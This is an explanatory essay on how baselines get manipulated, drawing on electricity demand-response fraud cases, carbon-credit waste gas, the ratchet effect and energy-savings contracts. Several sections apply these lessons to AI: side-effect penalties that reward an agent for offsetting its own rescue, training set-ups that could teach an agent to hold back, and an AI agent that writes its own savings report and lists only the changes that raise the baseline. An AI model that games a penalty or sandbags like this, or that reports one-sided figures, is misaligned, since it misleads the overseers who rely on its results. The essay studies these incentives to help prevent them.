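
The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise all of them at once.

Suppose a model chooses equally often between an action that scores 12 and one that scores 10. In the simplest setup, training adjusts the model toward the better action by half the score when it tries that action, and by minus half the score when it tries the other. Without a baseline, the adjustments are +6 and −5, which average +0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 11 from each score makes both adjustments +0.5. Engineers use baselines because they remove noise like this without changing the average. But if the baseline is 12 after the better action and 8 after the worse one, the adjustments are 0 and −1, and training pushes the model toward the worse action.

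### What a wasted kilowatt-hour can earn

Demand-response programmes pay electricity customers to use less than their baseline when power is scarce. The baseline is usually the customer's average use at the same hours on recent ordinary days, so customers can change it by changing how much power they use on those days.

Say the baseline averages n = 10 ordinary days, power costs p = $0.10 per kWh, the rebate is r = $0.50 for each kWh below the baseline, and k = 4 events share the same baseline. A customer who wastes one extra kWh during the relevant hours on each of the ten days pays 10 × $0.10 = $1.00. The baseline rises by one kWh, so each event appears to produce one more kWh of reduction, and the customer receives 4 × $0.50 = $2.00. Inflation pays whenever

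k × r > n × p

At these prices, the customer breaks even with two events and loses money with only one. The operator pays $2.00 and gets no reduction for it.

Some baselines cost less to inflate than others. Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, list the rules of three US grid operators. California's rule averages all ten recent weekdays, New York's rule averages the highest five of ten, and the rule at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, averages the highest four of five. If the customer's days are otherwise alike, the customer can inflate New York's baseline by wasting power on five days instead of ten, which lowers the cost to $0.50 and leaves the gain at $2.00.

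In the simplest case, there is one baseline day and one event, both known in advance, and the condition becomes r > p. *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) gives the same result: if the rebate exceeds the price of power, the customer uses as much as it physically can while the operator is setting the baseline. The paper then proposes a contract to elicit truthful baselines.

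Customers seldom know the dates of events so far ahead, but this uncertainty mostly doesn't remove the incentive to waste electricity. Suppose each day is an event day with probability q, independently of the others, and the customer learns that morning whether it is one. On average, q/(1 − q) events fall between one ordinary day and the next. A kWh wasted on an ordinary day stays in a ten-day average for ten of these gaps and adds a tenth of a kWh to the apparent reduction at each event. The two tens cancel, so the expected gain per wasted kWh is r × q/(1 − q). With the prices above, waste pays on average if more than one day in six is an event day.

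The cancellation also means that a longer averaging period does little to prevent manipulation. In Wang and Tang's simulations, the amount of manipulation hardly changed between windows of three and seven days, as long as the baseline averaged every day in the window.

Their model is more realistic than this arithmetic because it counts the benefit the customer gets from the extra power, such as a cooler flat, which offsets part of its price. They proved that a customer who maximises expected payoff never uses less than they otherwise would on ordinary days and never uses more on event days. In simulations based on one apartment's meter data, with power at 12 cents per kWh and events on about 30% of days, manipulation increased as the rebate rose from 6 to 12 to 18 cents. At 6 cents, it almost vanished when the baseline averaged all seven days in the window. A low rebate therefore helps limit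 manipulation, but it also gives the customer less reason to save power when the grid needs it.

*Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulates a year in a Honolulu home with solar panels and a 27 kWh battery. The home is enrolled in a demand response programme whose events run from 5 to 9 p.m. Each day, a controller schedules the battery to minimise the household's expected costs over the next 35 days, given only the probability of an event on each day. The paper compares the result with the same home outside the programme.

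| Payment per kW of reduction, per month | Average load in the baseline | Average load during events | Apparent reduction | Share due to baseline inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outside the programme) | 0.1 kW | 0.1 kW | about 0 | – |
| $2 | 1.1 kW | −0.4 kW | 1.5 kW | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 kW | −1.7 kW | 6.4 kW | 73% |

The negative loads mean that the home was sending power to the grid, so part of the reduction was real. The rest came from buying more power on ordinary evenings than the home would have bought outside the programme. That share ranged from 3% in January to 94% in October at the lower payment. These results come from one simulated home with a nearly optimal controller, so they indicate the size of the incentive, not how real customers behave. The controller was minimising a bill and had no instruction to inflate the baseline. Ellman and Xiao point out that owners of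 such batteries might manipulate their baselines without knowing it.

### Stadium lights in Baltimore

On 24 September 2010, witnesses saw the lights on at Camden Yards, the Orioles' baseball park in Baltimore, although there was no game that day. PJM, the regional grid operator, had just declared an emergency that would start two hours later. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, explains the incentive. Enerwise Global Technologies, the company that had enrolled the stadium's owner, could measure a reduction by comparing power use during an event with use in the hours around it. Under that method, a customer with two hours' notice can make its reduction look larger by wasting power before the event starts.

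The stadium's staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before events. Before a test in August 2009, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then powered them down 15 minutes before the test began.

Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, invest $500,000 in metering and control equipment, and give up $20,726 in profit plus interest. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation. Enerwise made no money from the lights. In the 2009 test, its customers in the area together beat their target by more than the lights and other equipment added. In 2010 PJM noticed the extra load and refused to let Enerwise use the same-day comparison, but the stadium still met its commitment under another method. The $20,726 related to a backup generator that the stadium could not reliably run alongside its other one. Enerwise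 had kept it working through the test with a temporary fix.

### Paper mills in Maine

Two paper mills in Maine made money from inflated baselines, according to FERC. Both joined a programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator, in July 2007. The operator set a new customer's baseline from its first five business days and then updated it daily, leaving out any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to reduce load. If the operator accepted a customer's offers every day, the customer could keep its first baseline indefinitely. In the notation of the worked example, n was 5 and k could count every weekday for months.

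The Rumford mill normally generated nearly all of its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Rumford Paper, a consultant named Richard Silkman proposed that the mill turn down its generator during the five baseline days and buy power from the grid instead. The mill expected to spend an extra $120,000 and recover it within a week. After those days, it ran its generator as usual and offered reductions every weekday at close to the lowest permitted price. It received $2,836,419 in just over six months without ever reducing its consumption in response to an accepted offer.

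The Lincoln mill did the same on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) puts the cost of its extra grid power at about $10,000. ISO New England paid $5,015 for the mill's first day of reductions, and the mill received 85% of that payment, so three such days would have covered the cost of the extra power. By February 2008 Lincoln had received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent.

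Lincoln contested the case and gave several answers:

- Nobody had explained how a plant with its own generator should set a baseline, and neither the grid operator nor the company that enrolled the mill had objected.
- The generator was old and unreliable, so a baseline without it was a fair forecast of future operations.
- Running the generator was itself a form of demand response that the mill already provided. The baseline should therefore show what the mill would draw from the grid without it.
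- The mill bid low because it wanted the operator to accept its bids, like any other bidder, and its baseline had in fact changed nine times, from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts.

FERC replied that the rules required a customer only to run its plant as it normally would, and that fraud does not require a rule forbidding the particular trick. The timing is the most damaging evidence against the claim about reliability, because an unreliable generator would not fail on the programme's schedule. On each of the five baseline days, the mill's grid use rose from about 16 to 19 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. and fell back at 6 p.m., matching the hours the programme covered.

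The argument about existing demand response is more serious, since a working generator does relieve the grid. It fails because the generator would have run without the programme, as it had before July 2007 and did again in August.

Rumford's managers had repeatedly questioned whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm, Competitive Energy Services, had assured them it was. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. After the settlement, the firm stressed that Rumford had not accepted the allegations and that FERC had avoided having to prove them in court.

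The remaining parties also challenged FERC's authority, relying on an appeals court's 2–1 ruling that FERC had exceeded its powers in setting prices for demand response (Bangor Daily News, *Lincoln mill, energy consultant say court ruling strengthens fight against FERC penalties*, 2014). The Supreme Court later sided with FERC. In April 2016, a federal court held that FERC clearly had jurisdiction and refused to dismiss the cases (Troutman Energy Report, *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss FERC Penalty Enforcement*).

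All four cases ended in settlements. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists the original penalties for Lincoln, Silkman and Silkman's firm, and FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists the final sums for Silkman and his firm.

| Party | Receipts in dispute | Original penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
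| Rumford Paper | $2,836,419 | $10,000,000 | Settled in 2013 for $3,036,419 in all, because of bankruptcy |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $379,016 | $5,000,000 | Agreed to both sums in 2016, after filing for bankruptcy |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7,500,000 | Settled in 2020 for a $708,159 penalty and return of the $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman | – | $1,250,000 | Settled in 2020 for a $600,000 penalty |

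Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Paper Mill Settles 8-Year-Old U.S. Electricity Probe* (2016) notes that Lincoln, too, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its penalty was $5 million, but Mainebiz's *FERC, Lincoln Paper and Tissue settle $5M lawsuit* reports that FERC agreed to pursue only the $379,016, as one of the mill's many unsecured creditors. Rumford's settlement was the money it had received plus $200,000. The large nominal penalties therefore did little to deter companies close to insolvency. The consultants' case took twelve years from the start of the investigation.

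ISO New England closed the loophole faster by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour in February 2008. At the higher minimum, it accepted fewer offers, and it updated the baseline on the days it rejected them.

### Waste gas made to be destroyed

A larger case arose under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let projects in developing countries sell credits for reducing emissions. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 times as harmful as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A factory could earn 11,700 credits by burning one tonne of HFC-23, because the baseline assumed that the factory would otherwise have released the gas.

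That assumption was reasonable for gas the factory would have made anyway, but operators can influence how much HFC-23 the process produces. If a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 2% as much HFC-23, it has 200 tonnes of HFC-23 to burn. If the operator lets the rate rise to 3%, the factory has 300 tonnes to burn and earns 1.17 million more credits, worth €11.7 million at €10 each. Burning the extra 100 tonnes doesn't reduce emissions, because the factory made that gas only to destroy it.

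Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that the credits from these projects were worth €4.7 billion, while the equipment to capture and destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. The scheme's designers had foreseen some of the danger, so they admitted only existing factories and capped both the waste rate and the volume of refrigerant that could earn credits.

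The caps limited the problem but also gave factories a target. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for it, and that the credit rules appeared to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. Operators answered that waste rates vary with technical conditions and that they had followed the approved rules. Technical conditions can explain why the rate varied, but they do not readily explain why it varied with eligibility for credits. The second answer is stronger, because a factory could follow every rule and still be paid for gas it did not need to make.

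The scheme's board cut the creditable waste rate to 1% in 2011, and the European Union barred the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) report a still clearer pattern under a sister scheme, where every project of this type increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits.

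### When good results tighten the next baseline

If overseers keep updating the baseline, it stays closer to current conditions, and an old inflated figure eventually drops out. But this year's good result then becomes next year's baseline, so agents hold back to avoid a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose an overseer pays $100 for each unit above the baseline, and next year's baseline equals this year's result. One extra unit this year earns $100 now and costs $100 next year. To an agent that values next year's dollar at 95 cents, the unit is worth only $5. If it takes $20 of effort, the agent won't produce it, even though the overseer was willing to pay $100. A lasting improvement of one unit a year would earn $1,000 over ten years against a fixed baseline, but only $100 against one that resets every year.

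Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analysed this trade-off with the targets of planned economies in mind. Donald Roy had already seen it while working in a factory. His *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes machinists on piece rates who stopped at an informal ceiling on easy jobs because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more.

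A grid operator might leave event days out of a baseline because of the ratchet. If it counted them, a customer that cut its use at every event would lower its own baseline and, with it, its payments. ISO New England's rule protected such customers, but it also let the Maine mills freeze a false baseline for six months. An operator has to accept some of one problem to reduce the other.

Baselines in policy-gradient training also rise as a model improves, but this doesn't normally teach the model to hold back. The algorithm treats the baseline as a constant when it adjusts the model, and it credits each action only with rewards from the same training episode, so an action gets no credit for keeping a later baseline low. It could get that credit if one episode covered several targets, each based on the previous result. For example, an agent rewarded over a whole year for beating the previous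 month's figures would have the same reason to hold back as the machinists.

### Baselines for an AI's side effects

AI safety researchers have faced the same choices when trying to stop agents from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Their approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

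The independence result does not apply to these designs, because it assumes that the overseer subtracts the baseline from the outcome. These designs instead penalize the distance between the outcome and the baseline, so the baseline does not cancel, and an agent can reduce its penalty by moving the world toward it. Even a baseline entirely outside the agent's control can therefore create a bad incentive.

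With a **starting-state baseline**, the agent is penalized for any difference from how things were when it began. This includes changes it did not cause, just as comparing this year's energy bill with last year's includes the effect of the weather unless someone adjusts for it. In one of the simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi would change the starting state irreversibly, so the agent has an incentive to take it off the belt.

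The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. It corresponds to the energy industry's adjusted baseline. The agent can leave the sushi alone without penalty, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase toward a fall, and the agent earns 10 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so if the agent loses one point for every step on which the vase is still whole, it loses more than it earned after 20 further steps. It scores higher if it rescues the vase, collects the points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

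With a **stepwise inaction** baseline, each action is compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that step on. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2020) uses this baseline. The agent is penalized only once for each change. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

However, the agent's actions now help set the baseline, because each comparison starts from the state the agent has already produced. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shops, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. A penalty that looks far enough ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty and may even count as a new side effect.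 The inaction baseline would have rewarded closing the door, for the same reason it rewarded putting the other vase back on the belt.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of safety. For an agent driving along a winding road, it means letting go of the wheel, so the baseline at almost every step includes a crash, and ordinary steering counts as a large effect on the world because it prevents one.

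## Changing the baseline after the work is done

An overseer can limit an agent's influence over the baseline by recording it before the work starts and never changing it. In energy-saving projects, however, buildings change, and after a few years a fixed baseline may no longer describe what would have happened without the project. *When Energy Measurement and Verification is WRONG… What Do You Do?* (Waltz, 2002) draws on two decades in performance contracting to list changes that distort savings figures. One county's sheriff used a separate federal budget to build a fingerprint computer system in the basement of the administration building, and nobody told the facilities department. A tenant that worked two shifts a day moved into an office building, and the contractor didn't hear of it. A national park doubled the floor area of a building after its retrofit and still expected a lower bill.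 In another county building, an assistant chief engineer who had missed a promotion cut control wires from time to time, which made the heating and cooling run continuously.

The contractor caused none of these changes, but without a correction it would have to pay for them. Slow growth has the same effect. Waltz typically sees electricity use in hospitals rise by 3% a year. If a project cuts a hospital's use by 14%, that growth brings it back to its old level in about five years, even if the equipment works perfectly.

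Energy engineers correct for unexpected changes with non-routine adjustments, the last term in the savings equation. Waltz calls measurement and verification potentially the most contentious part of a performance contract. Non-routine adjustments are an obvious source of disputes because the two sides often negotiate them after learning who will owe money.

### Formulas and negotiations

In the office building from the worked example, anyone with the temperature records can recompute the weather adjustment from a line both sides accepted in advance. The server-room credit has no such formula, so the parties have to negotiate it when they already know the contractor is 10,000 kWh short of its guarantee.

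A formula can also be wrong. For example, a fixed allowance per person might suit office staff and be far too low for a laboratory. But neither side knew the result when they chose the formula, so the size of the error doesn't depend on which side needs the money.

The parties can often decide which kind of adjustment a change will need. For example, a contract could set a formula in advance for changes in occupancy. Under the University of Illinois' *Energy Services Agreement* (2026), a standard form for contracts with energy-service companies, the two sides instead review a change in occupancy when it happens.

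A contract's definition of savings can hide how much of a saving came from negotiation. Webb County (2016) published a draft contract with Schneider Electric that defined "Actual Savings" as the savings found by the agreed procedures "plus all adjustments and non-measured savings". Someone who saw only the total could not tell how much of it came from meter readings.

### Who may ask for a change, and who decides

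The University of Illinois form has separate procedures for changes that the owner reports and for deviations that nobody has explained.

| | The owner reports a change | Nobody has reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A change that the owner expects to move annual energy costs by at least 1%, apart from weather | Annual savings more than 8% above or below the projection, apart from weather |
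| Who acts first | The owner, by written notice | The contractor, by looking for the cause |
| Deadline | 30 days before the change, or 48 hours after an emergency | "In a timely manner" |
| Evidence | A joint review of the change in energy use | The contractor's findings |
| Who sets the adjustment | Owner and contractor together | Owner and contractor together |

For reported changes, the adjustment must follow "generally accepted engineering principles". If the two sides disagree, they have 30 days to settle it themselves, and then their senior managers have another 45 days. After that, either side can go to court. Until the dispute ends, the contractor must keep working under the owner's decision. This gives the owner an advantage at first, although the owner loses money when the baseline rises.

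The owner only has to use its best efforts to meet the notice deadlines, and the two sides have no fixed deadline for agreeing on the adjustment. They can learn in March that a server room is coming and still be arguing about its consumption when the annual savings report arrives.

The 8% trigger is also very sensitive if the savings are measured with a whole-building meter. Suppose the office building's projected saving was 50,000 kWh. The contractor would have to look for a cause if the reported saving differed by more than 4,000 kWh, about 1% of the baseline. In half of the buildings that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested, the prediction error alone was more than 5%. The contractor would often be investigating ordinary prediction error, and in a large building it would probably find some change to attribute the error to.

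Under the form, the owner's failure to maintain the equipment may also justify adjusting the baseline. Waltz describes a building where a software problem had disabled the entire automation system and staff were running the plant more or less by hand. If maintaining the software was the owner's job, a contractor could fairly ask for a higher baseline. The contractor would then get credit for savings the building never achieved, so even a fair adjustment can widen the gap between reported and achieved savings.

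The parties could give such questions to an independent engineer. The Empire State Building's *Energy Services Performance Contract* with Johnson Controls does this for disputes about whether the installation is substantially complete. Both sides share the cost of a neutral engineering firm, whose decision binds them. But the firm cannot decide payment disputes.

### How true adjustments can produce a false saving

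Waltz's clearest example of a justified adjustment is a Texas building of 1.8 million square feet. After the contractor established the baseline, the plug load (the power drawn by whatever people plug in) doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 watts per square foot. That added 1,080 kilowatts. The extra equipment would use 3.24 million kWh a year if it ran for 3,000 hours and 9.46 million if it ran around the clock, so the right adjustment could vary almost threefold depending on the hours.

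Waltz mentions the building in his advice on what to do when savings fall 10% to 30% short. The contractor can repair whatever isn't working, negotiate a higher baseline or pay the difference. The shortfall gives the contractor a reason to investigate. If the plug load had halved instead, the project would have appeared to save more than expected, and the contractor would have had little reason to count the computers. Waltz complains that people in the business often look only for the answer they expect and dismiss any other.

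Suppose six unplanned changes alter a building's energy use by +3%, +2%, +0.5%, −1%, −2% and −2.5% of the baseline. They cancel out, so the correct total adjustment is zero. A contractor that reports only the three increases raises the baseline by 5.5%. Each of its adjustments is accurate, but the saving it claims is too large by 5.5% of the original baseline.

To find the average effect, let each change be a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2% of the baseline. Half the draws are increases and half are decreases. Counting increases at their full size and decreases as zero, the average contribution of one change is

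2% ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.8%

For six changes, the average is about 4.8%. All six together would average zero, so the contractor overstates the savings by an average of about 4.8% of the baseline.

| Changes included in the baseline | Average overstatement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 4.9% |
| Only those that raise it | 4.8% | 5.6% |

An overseer would therefore get a more accurate figure by rejecting every adjustment than by accepting a one-sided list of true ones. On the office building's weather-adjusted baseline of 370,000 kWh, such a list overstates the saving by about 17,700 kWh on average. A true saving of 50,000 kWh would be reported as 67,700 kWh, making a shortfall against the 60,000 kWh guarantee look like a surplus.

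Checking the reported adjustments would not reveal the problem, because the error comes from changes left off the list. Ignoring changes smaller than 1% hardly helps, since the average overstatement is still 4.2%. The error also doesn't cancel across many buildings, as honest prediction errors partly do. It grows in proportion to the number of changes, so twelve changes would add 9.6%.

The result depends on increases and decreases being equally likely. If buildings tend to use more energy over time, as Waltz's hospitals do, there are fewer decreases to leave out. With an average change of +1% instead of zero, the overstatement falls to about 2.4%. An owner who looks for decreases as hard as the contractor looks for increases can eliminate the overstatement. Waltz therefore tells owners to manage the whole process and not to become absentees.

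### Baselines with nothing to adjust

An adjustment needs a recorded baseline. Waltz says a nationally known contractor once asked his firm for a fixed-price proposal to develop a baseline 18 months after the retrofit went into operation. The old bills might still have existed, but nobody could go back and measure the old equipment or count the people in the building. The contractor would also have known how much energy the building was now using, and so how high the baseline had to be to show savings.

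In another case, a school district paid $75,000 for a "detailed energy audit" and received a 36-page document that did not properly define the baseline. The contractor said it gave clients no detail "because they trust us". The district refused to accept the document and spent about a year trying to get enough information to decide on a $3 million contract.

Waltz's firm gave expert testimony on a third project, where no reasonable baseline adjustment could have supported the guaranteed savings. A sales engineer had replaced a consultant's computer simulation with his own calculations for new digital controls. He then guaranteed savings of $150,000 a year in natural gas for a building that had used only $50,000 of gas in the baseline period. At the same gas price, the baseline would have had to triple to support the guarantee, even if the building stopped using gas altogether. Headquarters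 could have caught the mistake by comparing the promised savings with a year's gas bills.

These stories show that a written guarantee is not evidence that anyone has checked the baseline. They come from an engineer whose firm audits troubled projects and testifies about them, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

### What courts and settlements have decided

Rulings on the size of a baseline adjustment are hard to find, but one case came close to one. In 2013 Philips agreed to install new lighting in 25 parking garages owned by the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which would pay for it from the savings over ten years. The contract required at least six weeks of metering before the installation to establish the baseline. The metered total was 19.19 million kWh, according to *Philips Lighting North American Corporation* (Woodrow, 2020), an opinion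 for the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. Philips raised this total by 8.4%, to 20.79 million kWh, because some lamps and circuits had been out of order during the metering.

The adjustment was right if WMATA would have repaired the lamps without the project, because the repaired lamps would have used that electricity and Philips deserved credit for saving it. If WMATA would have left the garages partly dark, the adjustment counted savings of electricity that nobody would have used.

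WMATA rejected Philips's baseline report, citing defects in the survey method. It later alleged that the first year's savings were 0.89 million kWh below the guaranteed 15.62 million. Philips's adjustment was 1.60 million kWh, almost twice the alleged shortfall. WMATA paid none of the $4.2 million Philips had invoiced, arguing that it owed nothing until the lighting met the guarantee. In July 2020 the Board held that Philips was entitled to reduced payments if savings fell short. It left the baseline dispute for a later phase, which would decide the amount of those payments.

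WMATA asked the Board to reconsider, arguing that the contract contained no way to calculate a reduced payment. In the 2021 opinion rejecting that request, Woodrow calculated the price from the contract's own table by dividing $685,659 of estimated energy costs by 7,376,876 kWh. The result was 9.29 cents per kWh, rising by 2% a year. This method worked for the price because the parties had agreed on both numbers in advance, but it could not determine the adjustment for the broken lamps, which was worth up to $149,000 in the first year at that price.

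Two better-known disputes over promised savings went to court, but neither is clearly about a baseline adjustment. Jackson, Mississippi, signed a $90 million contract with Siemens for water meters and a billing system, with a promise of $120 million in savings and extra revenue. In American City & County, two of the city's lawyers allege that installers fitted some meters incorrectly, that other meters never connected properly to the wireless network, and that the guaranteed savings were impossible. Siemens blamed the city for using the system incorrectly. Six months after the city sued, Siemens agreed to pay $89.8 million, and the city kept another $25 million of improvements to its wastewater treatment system.

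The settlement did not establish who was right. In its defence, Siemens attributed the poor result to something the customer did after the installation, which resembles an argument for a non-routine adjustment. But in their account, the lawyers discuss faulty meters, billing and the guarantee, and do not mention a change to the baseline.

Birmingham, Alabama, sued Trane for $25 million in 2022, along with two Trane employees, according to the news outlet WGNO. The city's law firm, Lightfoot (2022), says Trane had promised $80 million in energy savings and $22 million in operational savings over 18 years from upgrades to 119 city facilities. The city alleged that Trane manipulated its savings calculations and never intended to deliver the savings. Lightfoot's announcement does not give Trane's defence or mention the baseline, although "savings calculations" could include it.

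Courthouse News reports that a federal court sent the case back to state court. The federal court did not decide whether the claims were true.

### When an AI agent's workload, hardware or model changes

An AI agent's overseer can sort changes by asking whether each would have affected the work if people had done the work without the agent. Suppose a company's engineers fixed 1,000 bugs in the year before they got a coding agent, at five hours each. The next year they fixed another 1,000 with the agent and spent 4,000 hours. Against the unadjusted baseline of 5,000 hours, the agent saved 1,000 hours.

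During the year, the bugs became harder and each would have taken half an hour longer to fix by hand, which raises the baseline by 500 hours. The company also bought faster test servers, which would have saved half an hour per bug even without the agent, and this lowers the baseline by 500 hours. The two adjustments cancel, but a vendor that adjusts only for the harder bugs can claim a saving of 1,500 hours, and a customer that adjusts only for the servers can reduce the saving to 500.

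A new underlying model, by contrast, does not justify changing the baseline, because engineers working by hand would not have used either the old model or the new one. Suppose the vendor replaces the model halfway through the year. The first 500 bugs take 2,300 hours and the last 500 take 1,700. Against an unchanged baseline of 2,500 hours for each half, the agent saved 200 hours in the first half and 800 in the second. An overseer paying for that year's results should use the total of 1,000, but a customer deciding whether to renew should give more weight to the 800 hours saved with the new model. If the new model had been worse, the vendor would still not have been entitled to a higher baseline.

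The baseline does have to change if the customer would have used the newer model anyway, perhaps through a subscription it already had. The agent should then be compared with the customer using that model instead of working by hand, so the vendor can claim only what its agent adds to the model.

The vendor and the customer would also have to share the duty to report changes. The University of Illinois form puts this duty on the building owner because owners make most of the changes to their buildings. But an AI vendor may be able to replace a model remotely without the customer noticing, so the vendor would need to report new models, and the customer would need to report changes in its hardware and workload.

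Some of these adjustments can follow a formula. For example, METR used developers' earlier forecasts to correct for task difficulty in its 2025 trial. A company could have its engineers estimate how hard each bug will be to fix when it arrives, before anyone decides whether to give it to the agent.

Non-routine adjustments may be harder to control if the agent also writes the savings report. A person might find six changes worth reporting, but an agent could search a year of logs and find a hundred. If each change has a standard deviation of only 0.5% of the baseline, the hundred together would typically move the baseline up or down by about 5%. If the agent reported only the increases, it would overstate the savings by about 20% of the baseline on average.

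## Assumed values reported as results

Two parties can avoid arguing over adjustments by agreeing to use a stipulated value, a number they assume when they sign the contract and don't adjust later. In the earlier example of 1,000 new lamps, the contract stipulates 3,000 hours of use a year, so the contractor reports 105,000 kWh saved whether the lamps are on for 2,000 hours or 4,000.

### Why both sides agree to assume

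One reason people assume values instead of measuring them is the cost of measurement. Stetz, Webster and Bradford estimate in *Stipulations in Performance Contracting M&V* (2001) that a plan and baseline measurements take at least 40 hours of a specialist's time, or $3,200. That is over a tenth of the budget for a project costing less than $32,000.

The other reason to stipulate the hours of use is that the customer controls them. A lamp's savings depend on those hours and on its wattage, which the contractor chose. If the contractor's pay depended on metered hours, a customer that closed a wing would cut the contractor's income. Stipulating the hours makes the contractor responsible for the lamps and the customer responsible for how long they are on, and neither side can change the payment after signing by changing those hours.

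The arrangement is fair if 3,000 hours is an honest middle estimate, since the customer keeps any extra savings when the lamps burn longer. But Stetz and colleagues warn that contractors may overestimate use to make a project look larger and more attractive. If the parties stipulate the wattage too, the customer bears the risk that the lamps don't perform, so the guarantee covers almost nothing.

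Early federal energy contracts often stipulated values instead of measuring them. Schiller Associates' *Initial Applications of the FEMP Measurement & Verification Guidelines* (2000) reviews seven projects in the western United States that an engineering firm examined for the Department of Energy. All seven included new lighting. At four sites the contractor measured the lamps' power and stipulated their hours of use, at one it measured the hours and stipulated the power, and at two it measured neither. At one of those two, a Coast Guard station in California, the lighting was supposed to save $103,000 a year. The contractor there also assumed that every motor connected to the new control system ran at 70% of its capacity.

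The engineers point out that hours of use are usually the most uncertain part of a lighting estimate, while anyone can look up a lamp's wattage in a manufacturer's table. A contractor that measures only wattage is therefore measuring what it already knew fairly well. The engineers think contractors probably do this because they prefer to guarantee what they can control.

How strictly an agency checked its savings depended mostly on why it wanted the project. Agencies that wanted lower energy bills paid for better measurement, but those that mainly wanted a new boiler were less interested in the savings figure. Three of the seven agencies held a competition between contractors, and none chose the winner for its measurement plan. A customer that has the equipment it wanted and a contractor that has a plan it can easily meet both have little reason to find out the true saving.

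In a study of seven federal projects, evidently the same ones, Stetz and colleagues counted 31 measures. Contractors combined measurement and stipulation for 18 of them and relied entirely on stipulation for another eight. Seven early projects can't show how common this was elsewhere, but the federal guidelines of July 2000 allowed a contractor to comply without taking any measurements. The IPMVP edition published that October required at least one.

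### Four different savings figures

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these contracts fifteen years later in *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015). The terms in the table come from that report, and the numbers are calculated for the 1,000 lamps, with electricity at ten cents per kWh.

| Savings | Meaning | Lighting example |
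|---|---|---|
| Proposed | What the contractor estimates before the work | 35 watts × 3,000 hours: $10,500 |
| Guaranteed | What the contractor must reach to be paid in full, generally about 95% of the proposed amount | $9,975 |
| Reported | What the contractor calculates each year under the agreed plan | A measured 34 watts × 3,000 hours: $10,200 |
| Achieved | What the project in fact saved | 34 watts × the 2,000 hours the lamps really burned: $6,800 |

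The contractor in this example has beaten its guarantee and earns its full payment, although the customer has saved a third less than reported. Nobody has broken the contract. The contractor correctly calculated what the lamps would have saved if they had run for 3,000 hours, but the report wrongly presents that figure as actual savings.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, analysed six years of annual reports from contractors in the federal programme between 2005 and 2012. Reported cost savings were about 106% of the guaranteed amount. About 6% of the reports showed a shortfall, which averaged 17%.

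Most of the 6% surplus follows from the way contractors set guarantees. A contractor that guarantees 95% of its proposed savings and then reports exactly what it proposed will report about 105% of its guarantee (1 ÷ 0.95). It could do this every year by stipulating every value and measuring nothing, so an overseer can't tell from the 106% how much anyone measured.

### What GAO found in 20 projects

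GAO looked more closely at 20 projects with a combined contract value of about $824 million. In 19 of them, reported savings met or exceeded the guarantee for the year GAO reviewed. But in 14 of the 20, the contractor reported some savings that the project did not achieve.

Only one of the 20 projects, at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, reported a shortfall. It was about $76,000, or 18% of the guarantee, and the contractor blamed warm weather and a failed motor. GAO found no sign of overstated savings at that project. All 14 projects with overstated savings had reported meeting their guarantees, so an overseer who investigated only reported shortfalls would have missed them all.

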